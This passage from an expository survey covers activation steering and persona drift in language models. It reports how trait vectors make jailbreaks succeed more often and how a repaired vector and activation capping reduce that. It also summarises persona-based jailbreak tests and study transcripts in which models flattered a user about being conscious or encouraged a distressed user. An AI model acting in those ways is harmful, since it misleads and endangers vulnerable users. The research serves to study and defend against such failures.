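Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, measured this loss of safety and found a way to remove most of it. They steered three small models towards corrigibility (willingness to accept correction from the people in charge), power-seeking and self-awareness, chosen because these traits respond reliably to steering. They then sent the models harmful requests, either plainly or with known techniques for getting round safety training, and recorded how often the models gave an unsafe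 answer.

The obvious repair is to subtract the known refusal direction from the steering vector. This helps only a little, because a model has several directions that affect refusal, and the best-known one isn't necessarily the one that a given vector disturbs. Li and Kasneci therefore search for the troublesome direction separately for each vector. If r is that direction, with a length of 1, the repaired vector is

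v\* = v − ⟨r, v⟩ r

This is the same subtraction that can take flattery out of a warmth vector. In the two-number example, where v is (3, −1), suppose the direction that weakens refusals is (0, −1). One unit of v lies along that direction, and subtracting it leaves (3, 0). The general formula also rescales the result to v's original length, which gives (3.16, 0). This vector moves the activations 3.0 units along the original warmth direction, compared with 3.16 for v, so only about 5% of the shift towards warmth is lost. The loss would be larger if v overlapped more with the direction that weakens refusals.

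The hard part is finding r. The software starts with a guess and improves it by solving

minimise L_safety, subject to L_effect ≤ ε₁ and L_false ≤ ε₂

L_safety measures how much steering lowers the probability of refusal words, such as "cannot", when the request is harmful. L_effect measures how much the repaired vector's output differs from the original vector's on questions that bring out the trait. L_false measures any rise in the probability of refusing harmless requests. The developer sets the limits ε₁ and ε₂ to small numbers, and Li and Kasneci set ε₂ to zero. When a guess breaks a limit, the software gives that limit more weight in the next round.

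The table shows the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer at a steering strength of 1, averaged over the three traits and all the ways of asking.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Original vector | 12.5% | 35.0% | 26.8% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 10.8% | 33.6% | 18.8% |
| Repaired vector | 2.3% | 15.7% | 7.5% |

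With the repaired vectors, both Qwen models were safer on average than they had been without steering, and Llama was nearly as safe as it had been. Some individual cases were much worse than the averages. In Llama's worst combination of trait and technique, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 4.7% without steering to 51.2% with the original vector. The worst case after the repair was 8.3%.

Steering had less effect when the user made a harmful request plainly. At a strength of 1, the original vectors raised unsafe answers to plain requests by 0.6 points in the smaller Qwen and 1.4 in the larger one. This may be why Ibrahim and colleagues, who used a standard set of plain harmful requests, found no change in refusals after warmth training. A model can pass that test while becoming easier for a determined user to manipulate.

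Llama was more fragile, and small changes in strength had large effects. For plain requests, its rate of unsafe answers rose by 0.4 points at a strength of 0.5, by 8.0 at 1.0 and by 24.4 at 1.5. The repair cut these increases to 0.1, 0.5 and 2.9. Steering away from the three traits mostly made unsafe answers rarer in the Qwen models, but often made them more common in Llama.

### What the repair costs and what it leaves alone

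It is easy to make a model safer if it is allowed to refuse everything. When Li and Kasneci removed both limits from the search and repaired Llama's corrigibility vector, false refusals rose by 50 points and the trait collapsed. With the limits in place, the repaired vectors caused almost no refusals of ordinary requests. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, refusals were at most 3.2 points above the unsteered level.

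The repaired vectors also kept most or all of their effect on the traits. On average, they produced 105% of the original change in behaviour in the smaller Qwen, 113% in Llama and 88% in the larger Qwen. When the researchers were strengthening a trait, the larger Qwen kept only about 75% of the effect.

The claim that the repair keeps every condition within 5 points of the unsteered model refers to averages over the three traits. For corrigibility alone, at a strength of 1.5, one technique still got unsafe answers from Llama 12.5 points more often than without steering. The original vector had added 47.2 points, so the repair removed most of the increase. But a business that wanted a corrigible assistant would be using only the corrigibility vector, so the three-trait average would not apply to it.

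The repair also doesn't restore accuracy. Steering the larger Qwen away from self-awareness lowered its trivia score by 9.5 points, and the repaired vector still lowered it by 7.9. This is unsurprising because the search is designed to preserve refusals and the trait, and has no term for factual accuracy. Even with a fully repaired warmth vector, the baker's adviser could still tell her that her income is tax-free.

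None of the three main traits is an everyday tone, so applying these results to warmth is an inference. Extra tests on the smaller Qwen covered traits somewhat closer to tone. A vector for conciseness, which seems a harmless setting, raised the average rate of unsafe answers by 8.0 points. After the repair, the rate was 12.3 points below the unsteered level, and the answers were just as short. A vector for sycophancy raised the rate by 10.6 points, although it increased the model's sycophancy by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale. After the repair, the rate was 5.5 points below the unsteered level.

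Li and Kasneci also tried an averaged direction on the sycophancy vector, instead of one found for that vector. This cut the increase from 10.6 points to 4.7. Different vectors therefore seem to weaken refusals in partly the same way, but a developer with several trait controls would do better to repair each one separately.

### Part of the trait, or an impurity

These side effects could be inherent in the traits. People who want to seem kind soften bad news and tell white lies, and a model that learns warmth from human writing may learn those habits too. If so, a developer has to choose between more warmth and more accuracy. Alternatively, the side effects could come from training data and vectors that carry something besides the trait. A developer could then remove the unrelated content and keep the warmth.

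Several results favour the first reading. All five models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained lost accuracy. Prompting also reduced accuracy, though by less, and it involves no vector and no new training data that could be impure. The loss was greatest when the user was sad, which is when a kind person would feel the most pressure to agree. Joy made jailbreaks easier under prompting as well as under steering.

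A model prompted to be warm draws on what it already associates with warmth, but those associations need not be permanent. A kind accountant can sympathise with a baker about her week and still tell her that she owes tax. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but they leave open whether either would work.

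The warm style in the study combined empathy, informal language and inclusive words such as "we" with validating language. Telling a sad user that their feelings make sense is close to telling them that they are right, so the validating language may have caused some of the extra agreement. Training a separate model on each element would show whether empathy without validation also makes a model less accurate. If it doesn't, the trade-off comes mostly from how the researchers defined warmth.

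For refusals, the second reading looks right so far. If weaker refusals were an essential part of corrigibility or conciseness, removing them should have weakened the trait, and in most cases it didn't. This result may not extend to warmth and accuracy, because warmth is much closer in meaning to agreement than conciseness is to refusal. When Ogasawara and colleagues gave warmth and sycophancy separate coordinates, reducing sycophancy still made the model less warm.

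The same search could resolve more of this if it targeted agreement with users' false beliefs instead of refusals. A researcher would take a warmth vector, look for the direction that causes this agreement, remove it, and measure how much warmth is left. The test questions should include some from users who say they are sad, because an average over questions from cheerful users would understate the problem.

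## How character drifts when nobody changes a setting

Suppose the baker turns warmth down halfway through a long conversation, and an LLM judge scores the later replies 20 points lower for warmth than the earlier ones. If warmth also falls by 8 points over the same stretch of a matching conversation in which she changes no settings, the adjustment accounts for only about 12 of the 20 points. Because a model's character can drift without any adjustment, any test of a trait control in a long conversation needs a comparison conversation where the settings stay the same.

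### Personas that fade

Researchers first measured this drift using personas and other instructions written into prompts. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, such as instructions to be joyful for one and to use French for the other. To test a copy at any round, they replaced its partner's latest message with a standard question and checked whether the answer still followed the copy's prompt. Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds. It also gradually began to follow its partner's prompt, although that prompt never appeared in its own input.

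One suspected cause of the drift is that the model's attention heads give less weight to the system prompt as the conversation grows. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the weight stayed roughly level while the chatbot was writing and dropped sharply between turns. This shows only that attention to the prompt and consistency of character decline together.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues tested seven models and found that assigned personas faded over long dialogues, especially when the model also had a task to complete. The replies became increasingly like those of the same model with no persona. If ChatGPT's Warmth menu works through text, its effect could fade too.

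### The Assistant Axis

If assigned personas fade towards the default one, it matters whether the default is stable. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default persona inside three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers began with 275 roles, such as editor, consultant, ghost and leviathan. For each role, a stronger model wrote five system prompts, and the target model answered the same 240 questions under each, for 1,200 answers per role. An LLM judge sorted the answers by whether the model played the role fully, played it while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it. To get a vector for each role, the researchers then averaged the activations over the words of the answers that passed. They also collected 1,200 answers from the model as its ordinary self.

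The role vectors varied mainly along one direction, with roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at one end and bard, ghost and trickster at the other. The ordering was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default Assistant was only 3% of the way in from one end of this direction, but somewhere in the middle on the next nine.

Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis by the same kind of subtraction that produces a warmth vector:

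Assistant Axis = average of default answers − average of the fully played roles

If each reply had two activations instead of thousands, the default answers might average (5, 5) and the roles (2, 1). The difference is then (3, 4), and scaling it to a length of 1 gives v = (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying a reply's activations by the matching numbers in v and adding the results shows how Assistant-like the reply is. This sum, called the projection on the axis, is 7 for the average default answer and 2 for the average role.

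Steering confirmed that the axis affects behaviour. When an unsteered Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering in that direction made Llama and Gemma write in mystical, theatrical prose whatever the prompt was.

Much of this structure seems to exist before assistant training. The researchers took the axis from assistant-trained models and used it to steer two base models that lacked this training. The base models then described more therapists and consultants and fewer religious callings.

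### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues then measured the projection during unsteered conversations, with one of three stronger models playing the user. For each pairing of a user model and a target model, they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and the philosophy of AI.

In coding and writing conversations, the target models moved slightly but stayed within the Assistant's usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved much further from the Assistant. All three target models showed this pattern with all three simulated users.

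Low projections followed messages such as emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests for a particular literary voice. Checklists, technical questions and requests for edits kept the projection high. So the baker's adviser would probably be less like its usual self when she said she lay awake worrying about the lease than when she asked about rent per square metre.

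The model's position seems to depend mostly on what the user has just said, though earlier turns also influence what the user says next. The meaning of the user's latest message alone predicted much of the variation in the next reply's projection (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but very little of the change in projection from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). The data therefore only partly fit the gradual slide that the word "drift" suggests.

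This also means drift can reverse. In one conversation, Qwen's projection fell after a user told it to play a broker of inside information, then returned to the Assistant's range after several ordinary requests for explanations. Qwen had been consistently answering unethical questions, but it now refused to help with a fake passport in half of the samples.

A model's distance from the Assistant predicts harmful answers, but only roughly. The researchers gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question on the next turn. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52 across the models. Replies near the Assistant end were very rarely harmful. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave many more harmful answers.

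The printed conversations are more alarming than the correlations. After a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another conversation, Llama encouraged a distressed user who spoke of leaving the world behind. Lu and colleagues built these conversations to look for failures, so they don't show how often models respond this way.

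### Drift in real coding sessions

Coding looked safe in those 15-turn conversations, but real coding sessions can be far longer. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 sessions from people using the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. One session had 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps.

They copied the state of a session at various points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. They then discarded the copy, so the question couldn't affect the real session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judge scored every answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully Assistant-like), and the drift gap was

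gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

A model might say it has no preferences after filler, but pick Python and explain why after hours of real work. In the 9,643-step session, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 had almost none. Newer models aren't always steadier. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none.

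Here too, the change was already present at the earliest checkpoints and declined slightly afterwards. Text from shuffled or unrelated sessions produced a similar shift, so the cause seems to be real work in general rather than the history of a particular session. Coding agents periodically compress a long history into a summary, and across 169 of these compressions the gap changed by an average of only −0.03.

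That session came from a Claude model, so the test measured how much other companies' models picked up the manner of another model's transcript. This is still drift, but it isn't what would happen in their own sessions.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the Assistant Axis study. Lu and colleagues measured activations while the model answered coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask the model about itself. A model could keep coding competently and still become more likely to name a favourite programming language. Most people would call that harmless, and the baker might even prefer an adviser that gives a definite opinion.

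A short exchange inserted before the question reminded the model that it was an AI assistant and showed it the expected format. This brought scores back close to the maximum on nearly all models, but it also raised scores in models that had barely drifted. On tests of output format, a similar exchange that didn't mention identity worked just as well. The exchange seems to reset the model's manner in general rather than correct drift specifically.

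### Activation capping

A developer could also prevent drift by steering the model towards the Assistant all the time, but Anthropic, where several of the researchers on the axis study work, warns that constant steering could damage its abilities. Lu and colleagues therefore step in only when the projection falls below a threshold τ. They call this activation capping, and the rule is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

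The term ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of the activations h on the Assistant Axis v. If it is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise the projection to τ.

In the two-number example, v is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose τ is 7 and a user's distress has moved the activations to (4, 2). The projection is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4, which is 3 below the threshold. The software adds 3v, or (1.8, 2.4), which gives (5.8, 4.4), with a projection of 7. Activations of (6, 6) have a projection of 8.4, so the software doesn't change them.

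Despite its name, capping along the Assistant Axis sets a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which borrows the technique to control a model's reasoning, uses clearer terms, calling an upper limit on a projection a cap and a lower limit a floor. Ogasawara and colleagues set a trait to a level with nearly the same formula as capping, but their method also lowers activations that are already above the level.

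The researchers had to search for a suitable threshold and set of layers. Capping one layer had no useful effect, so they capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, in the later part of each model. The best threshold was close to the average projection of the model's ordinary Assistant answers.

Capping may affect more behaviour than Anthropic implies when it describes the method as a minor intervention that leaves most behaviour alone. If the threshold is near the Assistant's average, many ordinary activations must fall below it, and the software will nudge those too.

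The researchers measured capping's effect on harm using 1,100 jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona willing to help with something harmful. The unprotected models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% according to the paper, or roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. Even the larger reduction would leave a quarter to a third of these attacks working, so capping can't replace other protections.

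The capped models did about as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and slightly better on some. The researchers appear to have chosen the capping settings using the same jailbreaks and tests they report, so the trade-off between resisting jailbreaks and keeping these abilities might be a little less favourable on new ones.

They also replayed the troubling conversations with capping switched on. Qwen now hedged about its consciousness and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. Llama recognised signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. The user's messages came from the original transcripts, though, and a real person would have responded to the new replies.

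Capping is itself a trait control, and somebody has to choose how strongly it acts. It is meant to hold the model's character still, unlike the warmth menu, but a developer who raised τ far enough would push the model towards the Assistant at nearly every word. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* reports the same trade-off in its experiments, where thresholds that gave a stronger effect also changed more of the model's activity.

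### What capping might suppress

A novelist who asks for a bitter, superstitious narrator wants the model to leave its default persona. Requests for a particular voice were among the messages that lowered the projection, so capping would intervene in this kind of work and could give every narrator the same consultant-like voice.

The findings about the axis give some support to this worry. The traits least like the Assistant include poetic, irreverent and sarcastic as well as petty and zealous. When the researchers steered a base Llama model towards the Assistant, it described itself less often as creative, curious or open-minded.

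*Many Are My Names* (2026) adds indirect evidence from a different method. It breaks a model's activations into thousands of separate features. Some are active mainly in stories and role-play, and others bring out the Assistant. Suppressing certain narrative features removed the poetic devices and brought in the Assistant, either as a commentator on the story or in the characters' mannerisms. Suppressing certain Assistant features had the opposite effect. No other two groups of features opposed each other this way. But only a minority of the narrative features behaved like this, and suppressing features isn't the same as capping.

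The capped Qwen still played the inside-information broker, but it redirected the user's questions to legal alternatives or refused them. Lu and colleagues had suspected that capping might weaken "soft skills", so they included the test of emotional intelligence, and the scores held up.

None of their four ability tests measures fiction or role-play, so they don't settle the novelist's worry. I think it is probably justified at the threshold they chose, because the average role is far below it. Readers could test this by comparing capped and uncapped stories written to the same brief. A developer might then lower the threshold, or switch capping off, when a user is clearly writing fiction. But persona-based jailbreaks are often framed as fiction, so that exception would weaken the protection.

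Capping also has the opposite weakness, which is that it misses some changes of character. In *Social Priors* (2026), fine-tuning gave several versions of Qwen 3 32B different attitudes to other people, and all of them moved away from the original model along the Assistant Axis. The antisocial version moved furthest. Capping it didn't change its beliefs, and the average amount it transferred to others fell from $4.01 to $3.29, so if anything it became slightly less generous. A model can be close to the Assistant on this one axis and still have acquired values the Assistant didn't have.

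Language also complicates the choice of threshold. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* found that a model's default answers project further towards the Assistant in languages with plenty of training text, so a threshold calibrated on English could treat ordinary replies in a low-resource language as drift. The axis itself transfers better between languages. When the researchers steered the model away from the Assistant, an axis built in the user's own language raised the rate of harmful help by only 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis did.

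### Stable answers about a fading persona

Researchers can also look for drift by asking the model what it is like. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) did this with seven models and compared the answers with observers' ratings. They told each model to be a person with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, or gave it no persona. The model then described its working day over 18 turns to a partner who asked simple questions and offered no opinions.

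After turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in a standard ADHD questionnaire about itself. Three other language models, which hadn't seen the persona instructions, filled in the observer's version based on the conversation so far. Both scales run from 0 to 36.

| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
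| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Low | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| None | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The self-reports hardly changed, but the observers saw the high and moderate personas fade. GPT-5.1's high persona lost 5.5 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's lost only 1.6.

The steady self-reports are weaker evidence of stable behaviour than they seem, because the persona instructions were still in the model's input when it filled in the questionnaire. It could have answered correctly from those instructions even if its behaviour had changed. Models with no persona gave themselves about 15 points, nearly as many as those with the moderate persona, although the observers found almost no symptoms in them. A score at that level is therefore a poor guide to how a model behaves. Self-reports may be just as unreliable when a steering vector changes the character, but that needs separate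 evidence.

The raters' scores have problems too. The researchers point out that the conversation may have moved to topics that gave the persona fewer chances to show, and that the neutral partner did little to bring it out. The raters also had more text to judge at turn 18 than at turn 6, and may have averaged over it differently. Agreement among the raters fell from 0.83 to 0.69. Five psychologists had confirmed that the scores were sensible, but they checked single accounts of a working day, not 18-turn conversations.

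### What models do to each other

When two models talk to each other, neither brings the conversation back with practical requests, as a human user might. If the baker's adviser negotiated the lease with the landlord's software, for example, each could influence the other's character throughout the conversation.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They first paired each model with a copy of itself. These debates began in much the same place, but whatever the topic, each model's debates then moved towards their own end region, which Ko and Geiping call an attractor. These attractors also appeared when they removed the roles of supporter and opponent, and when they repeated some debates with different random seeds.

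Next they paired different models and measured how far each had moved towards its partner. They turned each final reply into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning and style. If s is where model A ends up with its own copy, t is where model B ends up with its own copy, and m is where A ends up with B, then the pull on A is

α = (m − s) · (t − s) / |t − s|²

A value of 0 means A moved no closer to B, and 1 means it moved the whole way. Suppose s is (0, 0), t is (4, 0) and m is (2, 3). The pull is 8/16, or 0.5, so A moved halfway. It also moved 3 units sideways, in a direction unrelated to B.

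The real results were similar. The average pull ranged from 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano, and the sideways movement was about 0.8 of the distance between the two end regions. Some of that movement may be chance, since two replies to the same message can differ in many ways unrelated to the partner.

Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so too. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 made their partners more flattering. An AI adviser whose level of flattery was carefully set might therefore become more sycophantic just from working with a flattering model.

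After every turn, each model filled in a questionnaire about its position on the topic. Several moved towards a neutral position, and GPT models told to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it. Grok 4.1 kept an extreme position throughout, even though its replies became similar to its opponents' in embedding space.

The best-known attractor is the "spiritual bliss" that Anthropic reported in 2025, as Ko and Geiping recount. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, more than 90% of the conversations went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols and very few words. Other companies' models show a similar pattern. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), a judge sorted each dialogue into six phases. Four models from four companies, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached the last two phases before the halfway point and stayed there.

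Some of the influence between models may come from the way software presents the conversation. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) stored each dialogue as a neutral record of who had spoken, then relabelled it for each model as "self" and "partner" before every reply. This reduced drift in all three models tested, compared with an ordinary transcript. The people who checked the dialogues also found that it eliminated echoing, in which one model gradually mirrors the other. A developer could make this change without altering the model's activations directly.

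### Why measures of drift disagree

Each of these studies measured something different and called it drift or stability. Projection on the Assistant Axis uses the model's activations, so it can show a change at every word, but it reduces the whole character to one number, which doesn't distinguish an angel from a demon. Changing the projection also may not change the behaviour a researcher is interested in. When Ding and colleagues steered a model along one such axis, the behavioural score didn't recover.

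Luo and Laban ask the model the same questions before the conversation and again at turn t, then compare the embeddings of the answers:

drift = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

Here A₀ is the early answer, Aₜ is the later one and E turns each into an embedding. The result is 0 if the two embeddings point the same way, and it grows as they diverge. Unlike projection, this works on models whose internals are private. But the questions concern the persona's worries, emotions and motives, which a good conversation ought to change. If a simulated client arrives anxious about a debt and the adviser solves the problem, a calmer answer will count as drift although the client's character is the same. The measure can also miss a real change. "I would sign the lease" and "I would not sign the lease" share a topic and nearly all their words, so their embeddings may be close even though the difference is what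 matters to the baker.

Repeated questionnaires are easy to score, but they record only a model's answers about itself. *Best Friends, Not Forever* (Wu, 2026) tested AI companions in 2,008 conversations with a 102-item questionnaire. The results disagreed with judgements of individual turns and depended on which evaluator did the scoring.

Using a different judge can even reverse a finding. Across all 57 coding sessions, scores from Ding and colleagues' main judge showed an average gap of 0.165 points on the three-point scale. When they added judges from five model families, some scores showed drift and others showed movement in the opposite direction, and the combined result was about 1% of the scale. The judges agreed much more closely on which models drifted more than others. A developer who wants to know how much of the baker's 20-point drop came from the warmth setting should therefore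 use the same judge for both conversations, and trust the difference between the two scores more than either score alone.

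## What happens when a setting changes in mid-conversation

When a user turns down a model's warmth halfway through a conversation, the new setting applies to the next reply, but the earlier replies stay in the conversation. They may include twenty turns of congratulations, which the model still draws on for every new word. Most steering experiments fix a strength, generate an answer and then start a new conversation, so they can't show how earlier replies affect later ones after the setting changes.

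### What the old setting leaves behind

After a setting changes, the old replies remain in the conversation and act as examples of how the assistant writes. Language models tend to continue a text in the style in which it began, so a run of warm replies should make the next one warmer than the new setting would on its own.

Steering can also leave changes in a model's stored data that don't appear in the text. When a model writes a word, its attention heads look up information about earlier tokens. Each token has a key, a list of numbers that affects how much weight the token gets, and a value, a list that carries the information itself. The software stores these lists because recomputing them for every new word would be slow. A steering vector changes the keys and values in all the layers after the one where the software adds it. When the vector is removed, the altered keys and values stay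 in storage and affect later words, unless the software discards them and processes the whole conversation again.

Controls that work through text leave different traces. If the software replaces an instruction at the start of the conversation, the old instruction disappears completely, but the software has to recompute the keys and values of every later token, because they depend on the tokens before them. If the software adds the new instruction at the end, the old one stays and the two conflict. Either way, pages of replies in the old manner remain and work against the new instruction.

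All this is reasoning from the design of the models, and it says nothing about the size of the effects.

### Separating the words from the stored numbers

Berg and Kaiser (2026) measured the two kinds of residue separately in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They wanted to know whether models act on pleasant and unpleasant internal states, but their method suits any trait control. They built a steering vector from passages about good and bad moods. A model then made six visits to each of two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and wrote a few sentences about each visit. They steered the model only during visits to one zone, then switched steering off and asked which zone it would continue in.

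Steering towards a bad mood produced gloomy passages, and the model became less likely to choose that zone. The gloomy words alone could explain this. So the researchers processed the finished transcript again from the beginning, without steering, and measured the choice a second time. Any preference that survived had to come from the words, and any difference between the two measurements had to come from the stored keys and values. Their measure of preference was

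m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

Suppose that after steering towards a good mood, the model is four times as likely to choose the steered zone as the other one, but only twice as likely after reprocessing. Then m, the natural logarithm of this ratio, falls from 1.39 to 0.69, so the words account for half of the preference and the stored numbers for the other half.

In a stricter version, the model wrote every passage without steering, and the software added the vector only while reprocessing the passages about one zone. Although the words were identical in every condition, the choice still shifted with the strength of steering in five of the seven open-weight models. Random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects. The stored numbers could outweigh the words, leading a model to choose against the zone it had described more favourably. Most models could still repeat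 an early passage accurately after strong steering, which suggests that the lasting effect of steering is more on how a model weighs what it has written than on what it can recall.

The baker's adviser might therefore still be affected by the warm setting in a way she couldn't find by rereading the conversation. But the experiment tested a choice between two meaningless labels, which is easy to influence. It doesn't show that this effect would change a verdict on a lease, or even the tone of the next reply.

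A model's stored keys and values can carry a manner of speaking. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to be a terse emergency nurse and asked why a sourdough starter had died. As it answered, they overwrote its stored keys and values in layers 9 to 20 with those from a run in which it played an anxious coding graduate. The model began to say "um" and apologise. Overwriting layers 1 to 8 had no such effect. However, the transplanted keys and values also encoded the content of the graduate's answer, so the model had in effect received part of another conversation. The test covered one pair of personas, with ten short replies per condition.

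The same researchers found that pushes at a single late layer didn't build up. At layers 24 and 28 of 32, the model's own computation almost fully reversed most pushes at the next step. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results from Berg and Kaiser, who steered at the middle layer. A vector added near the end of a model can alter the stored keys and values of only a few layers, while one added in the middle can alter those of half the layers. If that is the explanation, a developer could reduce the residue by steering at a later layer, but nobody has compared layers for this purpose.

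### New instructions against old replies

It is easier to measure how well a new instruction overrides an old style. In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the requested style midway through conversations of 5, 16 and 24 turns, 204 cases in all. They compared a new visible instruction, a steering vector and their own method, which computes keys and values from a description of the style and stores them in a separate bank that the software can swap. An LLM judge scored how well the later replies matched the new style and the old one. The table shows the new-style score minus the old-style score, so higher numbers mean a more complete switch.

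| Model and length | New instruction | Steering vector | Replaceable bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, all lengths | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 24 turns | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all lengths | 1.18 | 1.55 | 1.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 24 turns | 0.96 | 1.38 | 1.34 |

The new instruction produced the weakest switch in both models, and its score at 24 turns was about a fifth below its average. In a separate test on Qwen, prompts also lost influence as the researchers put more opposite-style text before the reply. Both results fit the idea that old replies act as examples. The bank's score in Qwen also dropped by a fifth at 24 turns. The visible instruction had the best reply quality, though, scoring 8.5 in Qwen against 7.8 for the bank.

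These scores measure how completely the old style disappears, not continuity. An adviser could forget everything it had agreed with the baker and still get a perfect score if its tone matched the new setting.

Conversation history doesn't always pull a model back towards its old character. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), a study of long-running AI agents, removed the system-level instruction that anchored an agent's persona. The earlier conversation sometimes sustained the persona and sometimes destabilised it. The conversation could also appear to recover when the persona had not, so a return to the familiar tone is weak evidence that the old character is back.

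### Switching back and forth

Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, adjusted a single neuron (one of the model's internal numbers) in Qwen3.5-4B and repeatedly reversed the adjustment within one dialogue. Raising its value made a fictional texting partner more distant, and lowering it made the partner warmer. The software followed a schedule of warm and cool turns in six-turn dialogues, and three language models rated how distant each reply was on a scale from 1 to 5.

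In 24 planned switches, the raters saw the replies move in the intended direction 21, 19 and 18 times. When a randomly chosen neuron was adjusted on the same schedule, they saw this 7, 9 and 8 times. So the control took effect quickly, even when the replies immediately before the switch were in the opposite manner.

The warm turns also seem to show no trace of the cool ones. Their average distance scores were between 1.4 and 1.6, depending on the rater, compared with 1.5 to 1.7 for the unsteered dialogues and above 3 for the cool turns. But the researchers point out that they didn't test whether warm turns were equivalent to the unsteered baseline. That baseline was already near the bottom of the scale, which left little room for a difference. The warm turns were also steered toward warmth, which could have cancelled leftover coldness. Turning the steering off after a cool turn would have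 been more informative. The software also applied each setting's steering to the prompt as well as the new reply, so it may have recomputed the stored numbers at every switch, in which case only the words of earlier turns would have carried over.

Within a single reply, the effects of steering can last much longer than the steering itself. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered models only at the last token of the prompt, or there and for a few tokens after it. Across four models and five tasks, including politeness, this brief steering often had much of the effect of steering the whole reply and did less harm to general ability. In one example, brief steering towards refusal made the reply begin with "Sorry", and the rest of the refusal followed without more steering. Brief steering also affected how models formatted a final answer after long reasoning.

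A warm opening sets the manner for the rest of a reply, whereas a new message from the user gives the model a natural place to change. That would explain how one token can have a lasting effect even though the model switches quickly between messages. Zhu and Zhu say that their experiments can't show whether the generated words or a persistent internal state carries the effect. Reprocessing the same text without steering, as Berg and Kaiser did, would help to separate the two.

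Some developers rely on this persistence. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a method that alters the stored keys and values once, after the model has processed the prompt, so that the change affects every later token. *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (2024) tested steering that fades to zero over the reply, because the words already written in the desired style increasingly influence the rest. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) also proposes fading the steering, mainly for reasoning in several steps. These schedules are meant to protect the quality of a single reply. For the baker, they also mean that switching a vector off partway through a reply may not make the rest of it neutral.

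### One essay under three settings

Blas and colleagues changed the vector twice while Llama 3.1 8B wrote an essay on *Finding Nemo*. The essay began under a vector for conformity to feminine norms, and its opening calls the film a "delicate expression of love, care, and the importance of connection". Under the sadism vector that followed, the essay describes Marlin, the film's devoted father, as enjoying his son's trauma. Under the final vector, for conformity to masculine norms, it describes Marlin's madness as "short-lived". A fish rescues him, and he sets off with "steely resolve" to bring his son home.

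The researchers describe the segments as "polarized yet smoothly connected", which is a fair description of the prose. The text stayed coherent through both changes, but the essay's account of its subject did not.

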